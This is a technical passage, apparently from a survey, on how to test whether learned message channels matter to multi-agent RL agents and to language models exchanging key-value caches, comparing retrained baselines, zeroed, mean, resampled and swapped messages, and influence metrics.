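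The result also depends on the agents' partners. In the hunting task, mixing agents from separate training runs did little harm to teams that didn't communicate, but clearly hurt teams that had invented their own messages. The usual comparison tests only agents that trained together. A channel that adds 20 points for them could add nothing for agents that trained separately.

### Removing messages from part of training

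Researchers can also remove messages from only one part of training, as in the "no comm." runs of *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*. In these runs, the agents acted in the environment without messages from the start of training, but the world model, a learned simulator, still learned with messages. So did the policy, which learns only from episodes that the world model generates.

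These agents therefore acted without messages for a million steps, but their policy never learned from inputs that lacked messages. Their score is not J(zeroed), because acting without messages also changed the recordings that the world model learned from. The paper acknowledges that the score isn't J(without) either.

On the two-legged robot, the silent agents had a lower average reward in all ten comparisons the paper reports, which cover five points in training, from 500,000 to 1 million steps, under two safety limits. This makes bad luck a less likely explanation for the fall in reward from 2,527 to 982, which was weak evidence on its own because the three silent runs varied so much.

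| Average reward, two-legged robot | With messages | Acting without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Looser limit, 500,000 steps | 2,000 | 960 |
| Looser limit, 1 million steps | 2,527 | 982 |
| Tighter limit, 500,000 steps | 1,642 | 717 |
| Tighter limit, 1 million steps | 1,974 | 1,166 |

The comparisons at different points in training use the same runs, so there are six runs with messages and six without, not thirty of each. The comparisons are good evidence that this policy needs messages when it acts. It remains unknown whether the robot's controllers would need a channel if they had learned without one.

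The designs covered so far differ in when the messages were missing.

| Design | Acting during training | Learning updates | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time removal | messages | messages | no messages |
| Silent acting with a communicating world model | no messages | messages | no messages |
| Gradual replacement by reconstructions | messages fade out | messages fade out | no messages |
| Direct channel, then coded hints | messages, then hints | messages, then hints | hints |
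| Retrained baseline | no messages | no messages | no messages |

### The data-processing critique

The remove-and-retrain test that Hooker and colleagues devised for image classifiers has drawn a similar objection. Song, Cha and Seo argue in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2026) that a better score on this test doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation of the classifier. They first posted the argument in 2023.

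The test evaluates importance maps, which score each pixel by how much it matters to a particular classifier. Lower accuracy after retraining counts as a better result for the map.

The critique starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. The mutual information I(Z; A) measures how much A reveals about Z. Let Z stand for the classifier together with the method used to explain it, A for the resulting map, and X for the image. If someone computes a new map Ã from A alone, for example by blurring it, then

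I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).

For any given image, the blurred map can't contain more information about the classifier than the original map. If the test scored maps only on that information, blurring could never improve a score.

Song and colleagues prove with a small example that such processing can improve the result. An input consists of two independent coin flips, X₁ and X₂, and the correct label is X₁. Depending on Z, the map ranks either X₁ or X₂ first, each half of the time. Deleting the top-ranked feature and retraining gives an accuracy of 75% at best. If both versions of the map are replaced with a fixed one that always ranks X₁ first, retrained accuracy falls to 50%. This counts as an improvement, even though the new map doesn't depend on Z and so carries no information about it.

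They then applied two simple filters to real maps from image datasets. One filter blurs a map, and the other spreads its highest values to neighbouring pixels. They made 81 comparisons for each filter, covering nine kinds of map, three datasets and three amounts of deletion. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of them, and the other filter did so in 74. The direction is very consistent, although the counts overstate the amount of independent evidence because many of the comparisons share the same images and some differences are small.

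The likely reason is the shape of the deleted area, since blurring a map makes its deletions clump together. On a dataset of bird photographs, the researchers deleted half of each image without using any information about the classifier. Retrained accuracy was 71% when they deleted scattered random pixels and 28% when they deleted a single random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can recover much more of the missing detail when the gaps are scattered than when there is one large hole.

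This problem with shapes mostly doesn't affect communication channels, because a retrained baseline removes the whole message input from every agent, so there is no map to blur. The problem could return if researchers ranked individual messages by importance, deleted the top fifth and retrained. Deleting messages from 20 consecutive steps might do more harm than deleting 20 scattered ones, regardless of which messages the original agents relied on.

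The more basic objection does carry over. A retrained classifier's accuracy depends on what the remaining pixels contain, not on which pixels the original classifier used. Likewise, J(without) depends on what new agents can learn from their observations and from each other's behaviour. For a fixed task and training method, the comparison uses the trained pair only through its score, J(with). The data processing inequality therefore applies here too, and subtracting J(without), which comes from other agents, can't reveal anything more about that pair.

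An importance map is supposed to explain one particular classifier, so a test that depends more on the data than on the classifier partly misses its purpose. The problem is less serious for channels. Researchers who want to know whether a channel helps agents learn are asking about the training process, so the retrained comparison is still the right test for them.

### Cost, and models that an auditor can't retrain

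Training can take even longer than the 48 hours of Zhao and colleagues' StarCraft task. Wang and colleagues report about 150 hours of training for Hanabi agents that learn only from new games, and about 20 hours for agents that also reuse old ones.

Computing time isn't always a good reason to omit the baseline, though. In the experiments with learned simulators, a million steps with the two-legged robot took about 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor, so three runs of the missing baseline would have taken roughly 14 hours. The number of steps alone is a poor guide to how long a baseline will take. In a StarCraft battle, the same method needed 16.3 hours for only 100,000 steps, because the system learns after every episode and the battles are short.

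An auditor can rarely retrain another organisation's large model, because that would take the training data, the code and settings, and computing power on the developer's scale. A release may include the model's weights, or only access through an online service. If two language models communicate through a small trained connector, an auditor might be able to retrain the connector. But the two models would keep what they had already learned, so this would be another intermediate design.

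The auditor mainly needs to know whether the released model relies on its messages. Retraining can't show this, even with unlimited computing power, because it produces a different model from the one people are using. The auditor has to keep the released model's weights fixed and change the messages it receives.

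## Changing the message while the agent stays fixed

An experimenter can alter what a fixed agent receives by zeroing the message, replacing it with the average message, adding noise to it, or delivering one from another episode. Each method removes something different, so the same agent's performance can drop by very different amounts.

### What to put in the message's place

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind door A or door B. The speaker knows which, and sends a message m, which is 4 for A and 6 for B. The listener also sees a hint o, which is −1 for A and +1 for B and is correct 80% of the time. After training, the listener opens B when m − 5 + o/2 is positive and A otherwise. The message outweighs the hint, so this listener always succeeds. A listener trained without messages would follow the hint and succeed 80% of the time, so the value of the channel is 20 percentage points.

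In the table, m is the real message, m′ is a message from another, randomly chosen episode, and E is an average over episodes.

| Replacement | Listener receives | Preserves | Destroys | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | m | everything | nothing | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | nothing | the content and the usual size of the input | 50% |
| Mean | E[m′] = 5 | what all messages have in common | all variation | 80% |
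| Noise | m + ε, where ε is normal with standard deviation 1 | part of the content | precision | 88% |
| Resampled | m′ | how often each message occurs | the link to this episode | 50% |
| Best constant | c* = 5 | what the constant itself conveys | all variation | 80% |

With zeros, the score is always far below 0, so the listener always opens A. With the mean, the first two terms cancel, so the hint determines the choice. A resampled message outweighs the hint, although the message contains no information about this episode. The drop from resampling is therefore as large as the drop from zeros, even though the listener has received both 4 and 6 many times. Noise gives the smallest drop because much of the message gets through.

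McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out that replacing a value with its mean averages the values, whereas resampling averages their effects. In the example, success is 80% with the average message but averages 50% over resampled messages. They also define noise differently, adding it to the network's original input and using the resulting value. For a channel, this would mean adding noise to what the speaker sees, so the listener still receives a message the speaker produced.

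With one-hot messages, the mean is a list of symbol frequencies, such as (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The listener has never received this mixture, but its entries add up to 1, so the mixture gives the first layer the same average input as real messages do. If an agent's message never changes, the mean and the resampled message are both identical to the real one, so neither causes the false alarm that zeroing does.

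The last row of the table comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They choose the constant c that minimises

E[L(π(· | o, c), π(· | o, m))],

where L measures how far the output with the constant is from the output with the real value. They prove that no replacement unrelated to the current input can give a smaller average loss. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. For a channel with ten symbols, an experimenter could simply try all ten, at least if the constant has to be a legal symbol.

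This proof covers a single decision. Over many steps, random messages can do better than any constant message. In the digging game described earlier, a listener that always goes to the cell its message indicates would dig in one cell forever if it kept receiving the same symbol, but with random symbols it would move around the grid until it found the reward.

Replacing messages with even the best constant doesn't show what agents would have learned without a channel. In the earlier task where a listener could give up some reward to peek behind a door, the trained listener never learned to peek, and replacing the message would not train it to. Using the mean message gave the right value for the channel in this example only because the listener had kept the ability to use its hint.

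### Evidence from inside language models

The best evidence on how much the choice of replacement matters comes from interpretability research, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers in this field replace activations, the numbers that one part of a network passes to later parts, and call this ablation. The later parts are much like a listening agent whose messages have been replaced, since they learned to work with one range of inputs and now receive something else.

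Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a value can do harm. Deletion removes information the network was using. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the network treat one input as another or combine signals that never occurred together in training. Only the harm from deletion reflects the importance of the missing value.

They measured both in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on unfinished sentences about two named people, one of whom gives something to the other. The model should complete each sentence with the recipient's name. If Mary and John are out shopping and Mary hands over an apple, for example, the right continuation is "John". They replaced the output of one component at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For the median component, the table gives the loss from the best constant as a percentage of the loss from each other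 replacement.

| Replacement | Loss from best constant, relative to this replacement |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Mean | 33.0% |
| Resampled from another sentence | 17.7% |
| Taken from the same sentence with other names | 88.9% |

The best constant carries no information about the sentence, so any loss beyond what it causes must come from spoofing. For the median component, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the effect of zeroing. Resampling also did much more harm than the best constant, probably because an activation from another sentence points to a particular wrong name, while an average favors no particular name.

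A more recent result looks more favourable to using zeros. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits, the parts of a language model that seem most responsible for a task. Across five models and six tasks, they measured how much accuracy fell when they set a circuit's activations to zero. Because zero is an arbitrary value for the model, they repeated the main experiments with mean activations.

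Their conclusions held whether they used zeros or means as the replacement. The accuracy drops under the two replacements correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of large components, and at 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits made of individual neurons, depending on how they had selected the neurons. For one set of component circuits, their measure of a circuit's necessity averaged 0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with means.

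These findings are compatible with Li and Janson's. Two sets of drops can correlate perfectly even if one is always twice as large as the other. The necessity measure also compares each circuit with a random set of components of the same size and type, given the same treatment, so the harm that zeroing does to any set of components largely cancels out. And accuracy changes only when the model's top answer does, while Li and Janson's loss also changes with smaller shifts. Zeroing may therefore be good enough to compare several channels in one agent, but it remains a poor way to measure how much any one contributes.

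The choice of examples matters too. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same method, and showed that such choices can substantially change how well a circuit seems to explain a model. They note that replacing activations with mean or resampled ones removes only the information that varies across the chosen examples. If an experimenter resamples messages only from episodes on the same map, the replacement messages still carry whatever the originals revealed about the map.

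A fixed network can also compensate when part of its activity is replaced. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one layer at a time with activations from 15 other prompts. When they did this in the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost support for the model's original answer. The effect varied a lot between replacements, so they had to average over several. A listener might similarly fall back on its observation or memory when a message changes, so a small drop in performance doesn't prove that the listener had been ignoring its messages.

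### Causal influence of communication

Instead of measuring the return, an experimenter can measure whether different messages lead to different actions. Lowe and colleagues propose a score for this called the causal influence of communication (CIC). For a single decision, the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate a test game and keep the listener's observation fixed.
2. Record the probability p(m) that the speaker sends each possible message in this game.
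3. Give the listener each message in turn and record p(a | m), the probability of each action.
4. Calculate p(a, m) = p(a | m)p(m), and add these up over all messages to get p(a).
5. Calculate Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a)p(m))] over all actions and messages.
6. Average the result over many games.

Suppose there are two messages, which the speaker sends equally often in this game, and two actions. The listener chooses A with probability 0.9 after the first message and 0.1 after the second. The joint probabilities p(a, m) are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, and each action has an overall probability of 0.5. The score is

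2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

A listener that ignores the message scores 0, and one that always follows it scores ln 2, or about 0.693.

The effect of changing a message should be measured within one game at a time, because pooling games can hide it. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, the speaker truthfully announces its next action and the listener chooses its best response, which depends on the game's random reward table. Over many games, the listener chooses each action equally often after each announcement, so the correlation between the announcement and the listener's action is 0. But within any game where the best response depends on the speaker's action, changing the announcement changes what the listener does.

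The table gives the CIC scores that Lowe and colleagues report for their matrix games. The floor is the score when changing the message does not affect the listener's action.

| Game size | Symbols | Floor | Average CIC | Distance from floor | Games within 2% of floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
| 8×8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

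The formula in step 5 is a mutual information, so it should give 0 when the message has no effect. The reported floors are instead ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, the logarithms of the number of symbols. Lowe and colleagues don't explain this. Leaving one factor of p(m) out of the numerator inside the logarithm and treating all messages as equally likely would add exactly these amounts, but this explanation is a guess. Whatever the cause, only the distance from the floor is informative. A reader who took 2.303 as a measure of influence would conclude that messages mattered most in the largest games, where they had practically no effect.

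In the smallest games, the distance of 0.022 is about 3% of ln 2, the most that a message could reveal about a choice between two actions. This supports the conclusion that the agents barely responded to messages. But about 11% of these games were more than 2% above the floor, and the average distance among that 11% could be as high as 0.2. Messages may have made a noticeable difference in roughly one in ten of the smallest games.

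### Giving every message equal weight

CIC, as defined in the steps above, can be 0 even when the listener follows every message. Suppose the speaker always names the correct door. Within any one game, p(m) is then 1 for one message and 0 for the other. Because the message doesn't vary within a game, the action can't vary with it, and the score is 0 in every game.

Bouchacourt and Baroni raise a similar objection. If a speaker almost always sends u and the listener repeats whatever it receives, nearly every exchange is u followed by u, so the mutual information is very low even though the listener copies perfectly. In the two-action example, CIC falls from 0.368 to 0.017 when the speaker sends the first message 99% of the time, with no change in the listener.

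Their alternative, Message Effect, gives all possible messages equal weight regardless of what the speaker tends to send. Let z be the listener's next choice together with its next message. For a received message m, Message Effect is

Σ p(z | m) log [p(z | m) / p̃(z)],

summed over all z, where p̃(z) is the average of p(z | m′) over alternative messages m′ chosen uniformly at random. In the two-action example, p̃ is 0.5 for each action, so Message Effect is 0.368 however often the speaker sends each message.

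Bouchacourt and Baroni estimated the influence of messages in their fruit-and-tool game by sampling ten responses and ten alternative messages. They also counted the games in which influence went both ways, meaning that each agent's messages scored above 0.1 at least once. For agents without memory, this happened in 88% of games between communicating agents and 1.4% of games between agents trained on a dummy message.

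The size of these scores is hard to interpret. A full uniform average over ten symbols includes the message actually sent, so p̃(z) is at least a tenth of p(z | m), and the score can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3. The published averages go up to 5.8, so the alternatives must have left out the sent message at least some of the time. Leaving it out makes p̃(z) extremely small when no other message would have led to the same response. The large gap between communicating and silent agents is still clear evidence of influence, but a score of 5 doesn't mean twice as much influence as 2.5.

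Equal weighting can give a rare or meaningless symbol as much influence on the score as a common one, so a listener that malfunctions only on symbols its partner never sends will still seem responsive. Message Effect therefore measures how strongly the listener could respond to any symbol, while CIC measures the influence of the speaker's usual variation.

### The zero vector in the definition of listening

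Neither measure gives the listener a row of zeros. The formal definition of positive listening from Lowe and colleagues does. It requires at least one message m for which

‖π(o, **0**) − π(o, m)‖ > 0,

where **0** is the zero vector and the bars denote a distance between the behaviours that result. Their definition therefore contains the comparison that the same paper warns against.

The definition includes every listener that distinguishes between real messages, because if its behaviour differs between two messages, it can't match its behaviour under zeros for both. But the definition also includes listeners that merely malfunction on zeros, such as the agent whose message never changes.

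Comparing two messages that the listener could actually receive would fix this:

‖π(o, m) − π(o, m′)‖ > 0.

Lowe and colleagues' experiments don't depend on their definition, because CIC compares real symbols. The problem is more serious for tests that apply the definition directly, such as Zhang and Emu's version for language models. That test compares a message with its absence, so its results depend on how the experimenter represents the absence.

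### A real message in the wrong situation

The listener may have received the replacement message in training, but never together with what it now sees. For example, the listener might be in a room with a red door and a blue door, while the replacement message comes from a room with a green door.

The earlier listener with the score w(x + m) shows how much this can distort a test. Its message m always repeats its observation x, so the channel has no value, and zeroing the message left accuracy at 100%. A resampled message has the wrong sign half the time. When it does, it cancels x and the listener has to guess, so overall accuracy falls to 75%. Here resampling, unlike zeroing, wrongly suggests that the channel has value.

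This mismatch is the second kind of spoofing that Li and Janson describe, and it may explain part of their results. Replacing activations with those from the same sentence with different names did only slightly more harm than replacing them with the best constant, while using activations from a different sentence did several times as much harm. But changing only the names preserves more information about the sentence, so the difference isn't entirely due to mismatch.

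The equivalent for agents is to change only what the speaker observes. In the digging game, an experimenter could move the reward in the speaker's observation, leave the listener's observation alone, and deliver the speaker's resulting message. The listener would receive a message that fits its surroundings but points to the wrong cell. The experimenter could also take messages only from episodes in which the listener had the same observation, as the definition of J(resampled) requires. Exact matches will be rare in large environments, and an agent with memory must also have a matching history.

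A version of CIC for longer episodes avoids replacements altogether. As the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) defines it, the score is

H(a | τ) − H(a | τ, messages),

where τ is the listener's history without messages and the entropy H measures how unpredictable its next action is. Estimating the first term requires a separate model that learns to predict the listener's actions from τ alone. The listener only ever receives its real messages, so nothing unfamiliar reaches it. However, the score is 0 when messages merely repeat what the history already reveals, even if a false message would mislead the listener.

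Unfamiliar combinations don't always invalidate a test. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many standard ways of altering a network's activations push them outside their normal range. This can be harmless, or it can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use and give a misleading result. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests methods for telling these cases apart, using interventions already known to be harmless or misleading.

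### Influence is not the same as benefit

CIC and Message Effect don't take reward into account, so they can't measure whether following a message helps. For example, a listener choosing between two doors might follow the speaker's message 90% of the time. Its Message Effect is 0.368 whether the speaker always names the right door, names one at random, or always names the wrong one, but its success rate is 90%, 50% or 10% respectively.

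In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) argue that in practice a message should influence listeners only if it contains something useful, because listeners learn to act only from their own reward and can ignore messages. They gave speakers an extra reward for influencing other agents. They accept that an agent could influence others harmfully through its actions, but think this is not a concern with messages.

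Jaques and colleagues trained agents under 100 combinations of settings and random seeds in each of two games about gathering apples. Agents whose actions depended more on messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. But good training settings could increase both influence and reward without either causing the other. Jaques and colleagues caution that the result may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, since a speaker that misleads its partners would lose its influence over time.

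Their argument is reasonable as a prediction of the average behaviour that training tends to produce in the training environment. It doesn't apply when a fixed listener receives a faulty or dishonest message, because that listener can no longer learn to ignore its partner.

Messages can also lose influence without the agents becoming less successful. When Bouchacourt and Baroni gave their communicating agents memory, the average Message Effect of the agent with the fruit on its partner fell from 5.0 to 3.0. The agents' success rate didn't fall, since they could now also signal by continuing or stopping.

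*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still measures influence by its benefit, quantifying positive listening as the reward gained when communication is enabled. By that measure, a listener that follows useless messages isn't listening. The paper also describes an episode in which one agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message, and a blind partner immediately turns towards the prey. The message is the obvious explanation, and replaying that step with a different message would test it directly.

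## Swapped-message tests on language-model agents

Between July and October 2026, three groups tested language models that send each other internal numerical states as messages. Each group compared the right message with a swapped one, which was a real message produced for a different question.

### How one model passes its cache to another

A transformer processes text in layers. For every token (a word or part of one), each layer computes a key k and a value v, both lists of numbers, and stores them in the key-value cache. To process a later token, the layer computes a query q and takes a weighted average of the stored values. The value at position i gets the weight

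exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the length of the query.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that uses this cache as a message. The sender reads its prompt and then takes latent steps, feeding the output of its last layer back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. The system copies the sender's keys and values at every layer and places them in front of the receiver's own, so the receiver attends to them as if they came from earlier text. This works without training when both agents are copies of the same model.

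Zou and colleagues prove that receiving the cache is equivalent to receiving the sender's outputs directly as input, and they call the transfer lossless. The proof covers only what reaches the receiver, so it doesn't show that the transfer improves the receiver's answers.

The receiver is a language model trained on ordinary text, and nobody trained it to use this channel. Running it without another agent's cache therefore matches its training, and the message may be the unfamiliar input. This reverses the usual worry about distribution shift, which is that a listener trained with messages may malfunction without them. Running the released model without the cache also provides a baseline trained without a channel, so no retraining is needed.

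Latent steps are one source of unfamiliar input, because a last-layer output differs from the word vectors that the first layer normally receives. Zou and colleagues use a matrix to map these outputs back towards ordinary inputs, which raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points on three benchmarks. The correction doesn't always work. When Cheng and colleagues tried LatentMAS on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, a rescaling step shrank the latent inputs about 83-fold. All 100 test outputs degenerated into repeated fragments, even though the receiver had the necessary facts in its text prompt. The model wrote coherently from a cache made without latent steps, but one latent step per agent was enough to make its output incoherent.

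Setting the cache to zero also differs from leaving it out. A key of zeros gets a score of q·0 = 0, so it still adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator, while its zero value adds nothing to the weighted sum. If the receiver's own tokens contribute S to the denominator, n zeroed positions multiply the layer's output by S/(S + n). In one of Cheng and colleagues' tasks the cache had 544 positions, so zeroing it would halve the output of any layer where S was also 544, but would barely change the output where S was much larger.

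### When only the sender has the facts

Cheng and colleagues compared five versions of the cache:

- The right cache came from the question the receiver was answering.
- The swapped cache came from another question in the same batch of 20.
- The useless cache came from a sender that had read irrelevant facts in the same format as the real ones.
- The zeroed cache had the right size but contained only zeros.
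- The random cache contained noise with the same mean and spread as the right cache at each layer.

Swapping only reassigns the caches within a batch, so the receiver gets the same caches in both conditions. Any difference in accuracy must then come from which cache is paired with which question.

In one set of tests, the receiver could not answer without the sender's help. The sender read four invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver saw one signal word and had to choose which of four names went with it. Because the researchers generated the names and signal words at random for each test, the model could not have learned the answers in training.

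They tried this on LatentMAS, C2C and KVComm. C2C uses a trained network to translate one model's cache for another model, and KVComm passes on the cache from only some layers, here 11 of 36. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over three runs of 500 questions each.

| System and models | Right cache | Swapped | Useless | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 1.8 |
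| LatentMAS, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| C2C, Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 23.0 | 22.7 | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| KVComm, Qwen3-8B | 31.6 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |

LatentMAS clearly delivers the facts to Qwen3-8B, and three other models gave similar results. The receiver scores 24.3% with the useless cache, about what it would get by guessing among four options, and 1.8% with the zeroed cache. Neither cache contains any information about the answer, so lost information can't explain the 22.5-point gap between them. Zeroing lowers accuracy by 98.2 points in total, of which 75.7 come from the missing facts and 22.5 from unrelated damage.

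Much of that damage probably comes from unreadable answers, which Cheng and colleagues count as wrong. A receiver with no information about the answer should get about a quarter of its readable choices right, so a score of 1.8% suggests that only about 7% of its outputs contained a readable choice.

They report readability directly for a version of the task that presents the facts as a short paragraph. In this version, the gap between the useless and zeroed caches disappears, with scores of 4.9% and 5.7%. With the useless cache, 20% of answers were readable, compared with 24% with the zeroed one, and about a quarter of the readable answers were correct in both cases. The unreadable outputs ran on to the length limit with the zeroed cache, but most of those with the useless cache stopped earlier without naming an option. Some of these may have been sensible replies that the necessary facts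 were missing. A useless cache may therefore not be a neutral control, even when it is well formed.

Zeroing can be badly misleading, as it is for C2C. The receiver scores near guessing with both the right cache and a swapped one, and chance could explain any advantage of the right cache. Yet setting the cache to zero lowers accuracy by 17 points, which on its own would look like good evidence that the receiver uses the messages. Cheng and colleagues don't conclude that C2C's published gains are false, since they tested one pair of models on one kind of task. With KVComm, zeroing lowers accuracy by 7.3 points, close to the 7.8 points lost with the useless cache. A researcher who had only the zeroing results couldn't have known which of these two drops to trust.

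Swapping has a different problem because the swapped cache contains facts about another question. On LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B, these facts pushed the score below the score with a useless cache. About 64% of the answers matched the correct option for the other question, compared with 21–23% under the useless cache. This proves that the receiver reads the cache, but it also makes the loss from swapping 88.9 points, which is 13.2 points more than the loss from the useless cache.

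Cheng and colleagues also gave the receiver the facts as text, alongside the cache. It then scored 100% in every run, whether the cache was right, useless or swapped. So the channel's value on this task depends on the receiver lacking the information. The perfect scores leave no room to detect a benefit from the right cache, but they show that a swapped cache did no harm when the facts were in the prompt.

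The receiver may have gotten the facts from the sender's prompt rather than from its "latent thoughts", because the LatentMAS cache contains the processed prompt as well as the latent steps. When the researchers used a mode that discards the prompt and keeps only the latest latent steps, accuracy fell to about 3.5% with both right and swapped caches. This suggests that the receiver relied mostly on the prompt, but the test isn't clean because only 19% of the answers in that mode were readable.

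### When the receiver can work alone

The other set of tests used ordinary benchmarks, where both agents read the same question and the sender has no information that the receiver lacks. GSM8K has school math problems, ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice science questions, and MedQA has medical exam questions. Each condition had five runs of 500 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LatentMAS and the difference between right and swapped caches in percentage points.

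| Model and benchmark | No cache | Zeroed | Swapped | Right | Right minus swapped (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.36 | 92.00 | 89.24 | 90.76 | 1.52 (1.08 to 1.96) |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.64 | 95.76 | 88.08 | 88.28 | 0.20 (−1.19 to 1.59) |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.04 | 92.96 | 93.68 | 93.68 | 0.00 (−0.98 to 0.98) |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.64 | 96.24 | 96.96 | 96.60 | −0.36 (−1.08 to 0.36) |
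| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.20 | 60.52 | 74.80 | 75.20 | 0.40 (−1.34 to 2.14) |

On MedQA, zeroing the cache lowers the score by 14.7 points, but swapping it lowers the score by only 0.4. A researcher who ran only the zeroing test would probably conclude that the sender was passing the receiver important information about each question.

Cheng and colleagues used an equivalence test to show that the effect of swapping is small, not merely undetected. They chose a margin of 2.8 points before seeing the results. They tested two hypotheses, that the true difference is −2.8 or lower and that it is +2.8 or higher. Rejecting both leaves only differences inside the margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −2.8 and +2.8.

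In the five MedQA runs, for example, the differences between right and swapped caches were 1.2, −2.0, 2.4, −1.0 and 1.4 points. Their mean is 0.40 and their standard deviation is 1.83, so the standard error is 1.83/√5 ≈ 0.82. With five runs, the interval extends 2.13 standard errors each way, giving 0.40 ± 1.74, which lies inside the margin.

All seven comparisons on Qwen models, including two with Qwen3-14B, were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Two comparisons on Mistral-Nemo-12B were not, so they don't show whether there is a benefit. The random cache reduced accuracy to 1.8% or less in every run, which shows that the cache reached the receiver, so a failure to deliver it can't explain why swapping made no difference.

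The intervals cover only the variation from the random choices the receiver makes while writing, because every run uses the same 500 questions and the same swaps. When Cheng and colleagues also resampled the questions, the 95% interval for MedQA was −1.64 to 2.36, still inside the margin.

The margin is harder to defend. It comes from the average gain of 2.8% that Zou and colleagues report for LatentMAS over agents that exchange text. Latent messages and text can both carry content about the question, so that gain doesn't estimate how much the right cache should improve on a wrong one. The intervals are more useful than the verdict, because readers can compare them with any difference they care about. MedQA is the most informative of these benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B alone scores 96.6%, so no message could add more than 3.4 points.

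Zeroing the cache lowers the MedQA score by 14.68 points, and the run without a cache lets us split that drop into three parts. A zeroed cache scores 3.68 points lower than no cache, a swapped cache scores 10.60 points higher than no cache, and the right cache scores 0.40 points higher than a swapped one.

Unreadable answers explain at least part of why a cache from the wrong medical question helped so much. Out of 2,500 answers, 34 were unreadable with the right cache, 554 with no cache and 660 with zeros. Among readable answers, accuracy was higher without a cache, at about 82% compared with 76% with the right one. The unreadable answers may belong to harder questions, so this doesn't show that the cache made the model's medical judgement worse. But if the model without a cache had been right on half of its 554 unreadable answers, it would have matched its score with the right cache. The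 apparent gain could come largely from getting the model to finish its answer in the required format.

With Qwen3-4B, the cache lowers accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 95.6% to 88.3%, and setting it to zero restores the original accuracy, so the removal drop is negative. This fits the idea that the message is the unfamiliar input here, although the experiment doesn't identify which part of the cache lowers accuracy.

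### Opposite effects that nearly cancel

Zhang and Emu tested the same LatentMAS relay on smaller samples. They ran the receiver with no message, with the right message, and with four swapped messages of about the right length, whose results they averaged. They split the overall effect as follows:

right − none = (swapped − none) + (right − swapped).

They interpret the first bracket as the effect of receiving any message, and the second as the value of content produced for this question. The last column of the table shows the same split for Cheng and colleagues' larger samples. All effects are in percentage points.

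| Model and benchmark | Questions × runs | Swapped − none | Right − swapped | Right − none | Larger samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 × 3 | −6.17 | +5.17 | −1.00 | −3.12 + 1.52 = −1.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 × 2 | +3.96 | −2.29 | +1.67 | 0.64 + 0.00 = 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 × 2 | −2.97 | +2.34 | −0.63 | −7.56 + 0.20 = −7.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 × 2 | −1.56 | +1.56 | 0.00 | 0.32 − 0.36 = −0.04 |
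| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 × 1 | +8.33 | +6.67 | +15.00 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 × 1 | +8.13 | +1.88 | +10.00 | not tested |

On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, the overall effect is only −1.00 because two much larger effects in opposite directions mostly cancel. The 95% intervals for both exclude zero. The larger samples give the same signs but smaller effects. With Qwen3-8B, both signs reverse in Zhang and Emu's data, but there are only 120 answers per condition, so the overall gain of 1.67 points is a difference of two answers. The larger samples show no effect of swapping with Qwen3-8B.

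MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, which leave the models more room to improve. The right content adds 6.67 points for Qwen3-4B, with an interval of 0.42 to 12.50. For Qwen3-8B it adds 1.88 points, and the interval includes zero. Zhang and Emu set a margin of 1 point for calling an effect negligible. None of the intervals they show for GSM8K and MATH-500 fits inside that margin, so their data can't establish that the content of these messages has a negligible effect.

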